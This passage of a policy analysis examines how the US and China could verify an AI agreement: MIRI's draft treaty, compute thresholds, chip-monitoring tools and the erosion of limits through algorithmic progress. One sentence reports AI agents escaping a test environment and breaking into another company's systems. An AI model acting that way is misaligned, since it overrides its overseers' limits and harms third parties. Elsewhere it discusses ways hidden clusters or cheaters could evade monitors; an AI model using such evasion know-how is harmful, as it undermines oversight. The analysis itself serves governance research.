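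The ozone treaties are the best-known case of a weak agreement that quickly led to a strong one. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research and cooperation but set no numerical limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

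Discussion under the Vienna Convention may have helped, but Downs gives more weight to a change in costs. In 1985 the United States produced and used more CFCs than any other country. Its main producers responded to growing evidence of harm by developing substitutes, which gave large firms such as DuPont a reason to lobby for a treaty instead of against one. In the deterrence inequality, a cheap substitute lowers the gain from cheating, so weaker monitoring is enough. That helps explain how the Montreal Protocol could work even though governments had tightened its limits far more than its verification, which relied mainly on countries' own reports of production and trade.

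The ozone case shows that a weak first agreement need not stay weak, but there is good reason to doubt that arms control could follow the same path. A country that secretly made CFCs could save money and harm everyone a little, whereas a country that secretly built missiles could threaten its rivals. Production figures for refrigerants might reveal commercial secrets, but they would not help an enemy decide where to attack, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off hardly applies. CFCs also end up in the atmosphere, where any country can measure them.

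Weapons sometimes have substitutes too. Van der Vink and Paine note that more accurate missiles made very large nuclear tests less important, so either superpower would lose less by obeying the 150-kiloton limit. But a government that no longer needs a weapon may also care less about verification, as the United States did with germ weapons in 1972.

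## Staged proposals for an AI agreement

If governments signed an AI agreement now, the first version would probably consist of promises to share information. A government can count the AI chips on its territory, announce large training runs in advance and report accidents without letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Other governments could check some of these reports against satellite images, chip sales and their own intelligence. Binding limits, and the inspectors needed to check them, would have to come later.

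The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles and describes six stages by which the United States and China might reach the treaty and then move beyond it.

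### From a declaration to a ban

The process begins with a joint declaration in which the two heads of state promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Each country would start tracking its own chips and share some of the figures, and research on verification would begin. In the second stage, the governments would set up secure lines between senior officials. Once a year they would tell each other in confidence what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware these use and where the data centres are. They would also give notice of training runs above an agreed size.

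In the third stage, they would negotiate binding limits and jointly test ways to check how chips are used. The limits would take effect in the fourth stage. During the last two stages, the world would use the pause, which might last decades, to work out how to make superintelligence safe and then build it.

In 1963 and 1972 governments accepted limits first and left inspectors for later. The MIRI draft reverses that order, as did the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 plan for lowering the nuclear test threshold. Both reduce the danger of lock-in, but the first three stages of the MIRI draft restrict almost nothing, and none of them has a date. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a full agreement does not exist, but MIRI's *Summary* says a near miss or public pressure could change this quickly.

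### Limits on training

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A separate rule bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train models that existed before the agreement, because anyone can download many of them.

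Companies had already trained models above these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose low limits to leave a margin for better algorithms, which let developers achieve more with the same amount of compute. For the same reason, they would ban research that makes training much more efficient.

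Chips are easier to find than software, so the draft relies on controlling chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the draft's assumptions, one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so N chips complete a run of C operations in

t = C/(N × 10^15) seconds.

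Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so someone who hid a cluster that small could break the ban only very slowly.

At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, use cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. They could restrict the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than inference (running a finished model). Meanwhile, the parties would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which might take two to five years. Inspectors could then check the chips remotely and visit less often.

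In US–Soviet arms control, monitoring started with satellites and became more intrusive. Under this draft, monitoring would be most intrusive when the limits took effect and could ease as monitoring tools improved. The parties would therefore have to make their hardest concession as soon as the limits began, which is a good reason to test the inspections in an earlier stage.

### Two years to find every cluster

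An appendix to the draft gives a timetable for bringing existing chips under monitoring. The largest clusters come first because they can train models fastest and are the hardest to hide. The table counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. The last column applies the formula above to the largest cluster that could legally remain unmonitored until each deadline.

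| Deadline | Clusters that must be under monitoring | Largest cluster that can wait until then | Most it could compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | – | – |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | 1,000 | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | 100 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

At each step, an unmonitored cluster could exceed the compute limit in the ban on new training by a factor of six to nine before its deadline. But no single cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP, which many existing models had already passed. The timetable therefore protects fairly well against a secret model larger than existing ones, unless someone links several hidden clusters.

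It protects much less against further training of old models. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the 10^23 limit in just over a day and reach 86 times that limit by Day 100.

The timetable also conflicts with the draft's Article V, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find, so the two-year deadline seems more realistic. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records would not reliably show where those chips are.

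### Who can change the methods

The draft lets a technical body choose and update the verification methods and training thresholds. An Executive Council supervises this body. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, and either country can veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries can recommend amendments but have no vote.

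A new method would apparently go ahead unless the United States or China objected. Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention work in much the same way, but here no vote could override an objection. The methods could include remote controls that switch off a country's chips, and it is hard to imagine either government signing without a veto over those.

The draft partly makes up for the veto by requiring a facility's owner to switch off its chips if the available methods cannot show what they are doing. A government that vetoed a better tool would therefore risk losing the use of its own chips. But the technical body decides whether the existing methods are good enough, and a government could presumably veto that decision too.

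### Warning instead of a ban

Daley considers a less ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China could continue to develop AI but would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. A large run would be a violation only if it was undeclared or unmonitored. AI laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what its consequences would be.

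Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on AI capabilities. It would also need less monitoring, because a state has less to gain from hiding a run that it could carry out legally by declaring it.

Harack and colleagues describe several ways to phase in monitoring. A government could publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about a document but can later be used to prove that nobody has altered it. For example, it could commit to a list of its data centres, reveal the list a year later, and gradually shorten the delay. It could exempt a few sensitive sites at first. A neutral third party could carry out the early inspections and later hand over to the rival government. Inspectors could check only finished training runs at first, and later check runs in progress.

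That last suggestion conflicts with Daley's argument that detection is too late if someone has already copied the model. Late checks could still deter a government that feared the penalty. They would work reasonably well for a first agreement on declarations, where one hidden run does limited harm, but poorly for MIRI's ban, which aims to prevent even one superintelligence.

In the mature system that Harack and colleagues propose, a data centre would produce cryptographic commitments for its computations. The rivals would jointly build and secure a second data centre, which would examine the underlying data and report only whether the computations had followed the rules. The rivals could also run two independent verification systems at once. If a cheater had a 20 percent chance of evading one and a 5 percent chance of evading the other, it would have a 1 percent chance of evading both.

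Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, which means claims like "we have trained no model above 10^24 FLOP" rather than "we develop AI responsibly". It treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. The first would presumably include MIRI's inspectors, the second cryptographic evidence about a computation, and the third monitoring devices in chips or networks. The paper is more cautious than the MIRI draft. It aims to support dialogue, and concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

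### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, no government had accepted foreign monitoring of its data centres or a binding international limit on AI training. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. In September they established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. None of these steps includes monitoring, and each government will presumably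 decide for itself which incidents to report.

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Even a written promise of human control would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

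In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. Auditing is a form of monitoring, but the accord is between the US government and American companies and gives China no way to check what the companies are doing.

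The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

The United States and China have part of the first of MIRI's stages in place and have agreed to one element of the second, a communication channel. They have not agreed to exchange chip counts or give notice of training runs.

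*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries exchange technical practices on shared problems such as cyberattacks, without negotiating anything like an arms control treaty. It would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) proposes that governments build an incomplete verification system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments have the political will. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, suggests starting with reporting duties and checks that apply when a developer crosses a set threshold, because these transfer to AI more easily than deep access to models and training data.

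MacCarthy and Schonander's approach is probably the easiest to agree on. But the history of safeguards favours Baker's, because the IAEA already had inspectors and a broad legal duty when Iraq exposed the gaps in the agency's methods. A dialogue on good practice would give governments neither inspectors nor a legal duty.

### Promising to accept unfinished tools

An AI agreement could set a performance standard for future verification tools, as Open Skies did for cameras, and specify in advance the consequences of refusing one. A clause for an agreement that starts with declarations and later adds a cap might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

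> 1. Each Party shall admit to its declared data centres any monitoring instrument that passes the tests in Annex A.
> 2. To pass, an instrument must have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an undeclared training run above the threshold before the run is half complete. It must wrongly flag no more than one lawful computation in 10,000 and report only whether a computation follows the rules.
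> 3. A Party may object within 60 days by stating which test the instrument fails. A panel of five experts, two from each Party and one whom they choose jointly, shall decide within 30 days.
> 4. A Party that still refuses the instrument shall switch off the chips that it would have monitored.
> 5. Existing inspections shall continue until an approved instrument replaces them. The cap on training shall take effect only when approved instruments are operating at all declared data centres.

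Paragraph 2 sets no fixed number of days for detection, because large clusters can finish a run quickly. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about 28 hours, so monitors would have half that time, 14 hours, to detect it. If the run used 1,000 H100s, they would have nearly six days.

Paragraph 4 lets each government control what it reveals. A government can refuse a tool, but it must then stop using the chips. Paragraph 5 prevents the limits from becoming stricter before the monitoring improves, which gives a government that wants to avoid the cap a reason to drag out the tests. It would help to set a deadline for testing, after which the cap would take effect and inspectors would do the checking.

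The clause would still depend on trust in the panel, and the United States and China might never agree on a fifth expert. It would also fail if developers found ways to build dangerous AI without large training runs, because the instruments could then measure the wrong thing even if they passed every test.

Parties could therefore make a meaningful commitment now, but mainly to tools whose purpose they already understand, as Iran did with the enrichment monitor. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring hardware outside the AI chip, for example in network equipment, might take only several months of focused work. A promise to accept such a device would be more believable than one about on-chip mechanisms that nobody has yet designed.

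### Why the leader might refuse

Daley's warning agreement would benefit two countries that both feared being surprised. He acknowledges that a country might refuse if it expected its lead to bring a lasting, decisive advantage, because warning its rival would help the rival catch up.

Suppose a country has a probability q of being taken by surprise, would lose M if that happened, and gains B by hiding its own training runs. It benefits from mutual warning if qM is greater than B. If M is 50, a country that is behind might have a q of 0.5 and a B of 5, so it would sign because qM is 25. A confident leader might have a q of 0.05 and a B of 10, so it would refuse because qM is only 2.5.

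The agreement is therefore most likely when neither country is sure of staying ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the American lead is still that short, the United States has good reason to worry about surprise. But if its leaders think AI is about to improve itself rapidly, they may consider a six-month lead decisive.

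Scher and colleagues reply that nobody would benefit from winning a race to superintelligence, because it would kill the winners too. The gain from cheating in the deterrence inequality would then be negative, and a government that understood this would be deterred without monitoring. This reply would be strong if both governments believed it, but Scher and colleagues say that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. If only one government believed it, that government would still need to monitor the other.

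### Secrets and the feedback loop

An article in Lawfare describes a way to check compliance without exposing secrets. One country runs agreed software on its secret data, and the other sees only the result. Cryptography lets the second country confirm that the first used the agreed software and the right data. Harack and colleagues add that governments should keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can walk through a data centre without seeing much of value.

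Daley agrees that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and he wants the inspected country to be able to check what information inspectors collected and kept. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. This does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile government. No safeguard can control what intelligence agencies infer by combining the system's results with other information.

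His main argument is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. A country that fears spying shares less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite that uncertainty and demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up the cycle, since it also helps inspectors extract secrets.

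Daley proposes measures he expects to slow this cycle but not stop it. Independent teams would measure how much each monitoring method leaks. They would also test claims about possible cheating against scenarios both countries had agreed on, so that opponents could not start a new technical controversy whenever a deal was close. The countries would begin joint tests before negotiating, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban, but in cycles much shorter than its two decades.

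The cycle is a real danger, but governments can break it, as Moscow did in the dispute over Soviet nuclear yields by accepting American instruments beside its bombs. Monitoring can also improve without revealing more secrets. A device that gives only a yes or no answer could raise the chance of detecting a violation while revealing less than an inspector would. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, new tools make agreement harder only if they lower the amount of monitoring a country will tolerate by more than they improve detection.

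## Whether AI advances faster than the tools for checking it

Governments could send inspectors into AI data centres now, but most of the tools that would make inspections less intrusive or harder to fool still need work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, although more physical access can often make up for missing technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on people, such as whistleblowers, and three on hardware, which a determined state could probably get round until researchers make substantial progress.

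The table lists the main tools. Its development times come from Scher and Thiergart and from the MIRI draft treaty.

| Tool | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether anyone moves them | Usable now |
| Power meters | Whether the chips are running | Usable now, but recognising what they compute is still research |
| Slower links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily join in one large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
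| Network taps with recomputation | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Pilot in 2026 |
| Location by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
| Secure processor beside the chip | What the chip is computing | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Mechanisms inside the chip | Location and use, with few visits | Two to five years, then one or two more to retrofit chips |

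### What inspectors could use now

Inspectors can count chips, look for signs of tampering, install cameras and conduct interviews without new technology. Whistleblower programmes don't need it either. OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, so a secret project of that size would include many people who might talk. A government could reduce the risk of leaks by using a small team that it had vetted and kept under surveillance.

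Power meters can easily confirm that a hall full of chips is switched off, because a single H100 draws about 700 watts. It is much harder to tell from power use whether running chips are training a new model or serving an old one. Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced state could disguise the difference, though inspectors would do better if they could briefly see the code and learn what honest work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses detailed measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings include training hidden inside work declared as serving a model, which is the kind of cheating treaty inspectors would have to catch.

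Training depends on fast links between chips, so slowing those links would limit it without anyone having to identify what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. That would block a training run across thousands of chips. But at the rate the MIRI draft assumes, 128 H100s could reach the draft's banned total of 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days. The example was not designed for that limit, and a treaty that combined the two would need smaller groups or another check inside each group.

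### Rerunning a sample of the work

A network tap copies the data that chips send to one another. Verifiers can then pick pieces of the declared work at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results with the copy. If the owner has falsified a share f of the work and verifiers rerun n pieces, the chance of picking at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5 percent of the work is false, verifiers who check 60 randomly chosen pieces have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece, and they need about 300 pieces for the same chance if only 1 percent is false. The number of pieces doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so checking can take fairly little effort even as data centres grow.

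But 1 percent of a large data centre is a lot of compute. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An owner who hid 1 percent of the chips' work could reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months, so verifiers would have to account for nearly all the chips' time.

Recomputation has two other difficulties. Chips often produce slightly different results when they repeat the same work, so verifiers have to distinguish harmless differences from false declarations. The two governments also have to trust the computer that reruns the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of the trust problem with a design, still schematic, for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking.

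### Making the chip report on itself

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes out and the answer comes back within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign each answer with a secret key. If its owner extracted the key, another device could answer from the approved location while the chip worked elsewhere. MIRI notes that current chips were not built to withstand an attacker with a government's resources.

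Scher and Thiergart see promise in FlexHEG, a design that adds a secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Tampering with the enclosure would destroy the chip. Mechanisms inside the chip could reveal more but are harder to trust because the chip's designer or manufacturer might be helping the state under inspection.

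Governments would then have to install the devices. Baker and colleagues calculate that precise checks might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Installing one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Research on verification tools has received little money. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025, not all of it for verification.

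The time estimated in 2024 for developing one FlexHEG device, under two years, has passed, but the work described in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is still at the pilot stage. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on one rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat its monitoring, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms are describing their own work and would benefit from more government demand for it. Their post gives no test results, so it is evidence that development has started, but not that the tools can withstand a hostile state.

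### Rising scores and shorter forecasts

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI systems into one index. Its *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166. Epoch AI later put that score at 169, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. The index cannot show when AI becomes dangerous, but it gives no sign that progress is slowing, which would give verification tools time to catch up.

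The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Every forecaster in the update now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the earliest forecast gave only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Forecasts that move so far in one update could move again. The main evidence for the change is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single laboratory.

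If the forecast is right, mechanisms inside chips will come too late. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that developing and retrofitting them would take until sometime between late 2028 and 2032. Inspectors, cameras and perhaps network taps could be ready by 2027, but only if governments prepared them in advance.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, governments may have years between an advance in the laboratory and its wider consequences, and could use that time to build inspectorates.

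But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. A training limit becomes outdated when developers can produce the same model with less compute, even if businesses are slow to use that model. Their argument is therefore more reassuring about the harm AI might do than about how long a training limit would work.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

The largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents, would need 730.7 days to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by r each year, then after t years the same cluster could match that result in

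730.7/r^t days.

The draft assumes that r is 3. After two years, the cluster would need 730.7/9, or about 81 days.

That factor comes from a 2024 study and now looks too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 50. Unlike most earlier estimates, his covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. With a factor of 10, the 81 days become about a week.

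| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Time on 16 H100-equivalents | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 183 days | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 81 days | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 hours | 1.2 |

Developers need no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. At Ho's best guess, a developer could therefore legally match the result of a banned run after two years, with no inspector present.

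Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites gains of two to six times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about six. The highest recent figure, which might be 60 times a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how fast the compute needed to reach a given test score falls. Ho warns that such trends often rest on a few models, and that developers can train models to do well on particular tests.

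A model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train is not necessarily dangerous. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. If danger begins with models that take 10^26 FLOP to train, and the compute needed to match them falls tenfold each year, matching them would take 10^24 FLOP after two years and 10^22 after four.

### Whether small clusters gain as much

The example assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress has so far strongly favoured large runs. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the pattern holds at larger scales, someone with 16 hidden chips would gain less than the table implies. But the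 experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the banned amount, so their results may not apply to runs near the limit.

By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress has had its largest effects on models below the frontier. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result, partly because of methods they keep secret. A small group without those methods would therefore be well behind the best laboratories.

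Much of the gain may also come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. Ho cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Learning from a stronger model would help a cheater under the MIRI draft, because anyone can already download strong models. Overall, the evidence makes the tenfold row too uncertain to use as a forecast for planning, but designing a treaty that works only if the true figure is 3 would be reckless.

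### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the limits as AI methods improve. To offset a tenfold gain each year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.6 after one year and 0.16 after two.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the first part of enforcement to fail would be finding chips that someone has already hidden. Inspectors could still monitor chips in declared facilities, though at greater cost. Governments could also still track new chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and their key components.

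Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That is more than 600 times the size of the clusters governments would need to find under the draft, so they would depend on sales records and informants. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A secret cluster with a thousandth of those 3.4 million chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days if each chip matched an H100.

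The case for tracking chips before an agreement limits their use is strong. If governments control all new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only once, and old chips eventually wear out. Lowering the agreement's threshold for computing power therefore works much better if tracking begins early. Lowering it would stop working if an ordinary home computer could train a dangerous model.

### Slowing the research

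Governments could also try to slow the improvement itself. If the banned limit is M times the level at which permission is required, the margin lasts

log M/log r years.

In the draft, M is 100. Cutting the yearly gain from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2 would extend the margin from two years to 6.6. By most estimates, mechanisms inside chips could be ready and installed within that time. They would help because they monitor each chip separately, whatever the size of its cluster. For the margin to last ten years, the yearly gain would have to fall to a factor of about 1.6.

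Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research the MIRI draft would ban, so governments could interview them and notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. Inspectors at permitted training runs could also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest someone had done banned research.

Slower average progress would not prevent a sudden advance. The 2024 study behind the draft's factor of 3 estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at that rate. Restrictions on researchers would also become less effective once AI could do the research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers research limits necessary for any restraint longer than a few months, but acknowledges that states might refuse inspectors access to classified programmes.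 Slowing research by half looks plausible if the United States and China both want it. Stopping it for decades, as MIRI hopes, would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips.

### Help from AI

More capable AI could also speed up work on verification. It could search monitoring software for flaws and help prove that the software works as intended. Baker and colleagues also suggest AI auditors that examine a data centre's records and devise new tests as they go. Unlike a human inspector, an AI auditor could have its memory wiped before it left.

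In 2025 they were unsure when AI would be reliable enough to do the auditing. Models have improved greatly since then, and trust may now be the greater obstacle. The United States and China would each be unlikely to accept the other's AI auditor without being able to examine it, and either might worry that the other had trained the auditor to overlook something.

AI can speed up design and software work much more than it can speed up manufacturing millions of devices, installing them and negotiating access. It can also help a cheater find flaws in the monitors. If AI takes over most engineering, a secret project would need fewer employees, so interviews and whistleblowers would become less useful. Faster research probably helps develop network taps and secure processors, but it could weaken the methods that are ready today.

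### Buying time

Slowing AI development would let the tools for checking it catch up. MIRI makes this argument about tests of what models can do, which currently lag behind the models. But a slowdown needs verification too. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that a government will not slow down for long unless it can see that its rivals are also slowing down, and that checking a slowdown takes nearly the same equipment as checking a halt.

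A first slowdown could rely on cruder methods. Governments could agree to switch off some of their largest clusters while engineers finished the verification tools, and inspectors could use power meters to confirm that the chips stayed off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because the owners would lose the use of expensive hardware. But it would need no new technology, and it would give the governments a reason to pay for better tools.

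Governments would have to act before anyone trained a model that was dangerous in itself or could automate AI research. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful of chips could run it. The best openly available models are each about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett considers passing this point almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspectors can later change its mind. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, such a model may be trained before the compute limits have eroded very far.

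### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that the world lacks the means to slow development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for doing so. They did not ask any company to slow down now, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 4 August there were more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

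A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development. Each company fears it would lose ground by slowing down alone.

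OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Their support makes it more than a staff protest, but it was easy to give because the statement commits them to nothing. Only about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google signed, according to a count quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the text understated the danger. Thezvi replied that milder wording let people sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed yet.

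On 4 September, members of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI companies to immediately negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that independent third parties could verify. Such a framework could test verification tools before governments had to rely on them, although companies cannot inspect a rival country's secret data centres.

"Pacing the Frontier" names no tool, budget or deadline. Amodo says that engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. For example, a device that confirms a data centre is only running finished models may not help confirm that a training run followed an agreed plan. Governments could choose those claims now and start training inspectors at data centres whose owners volunteer.
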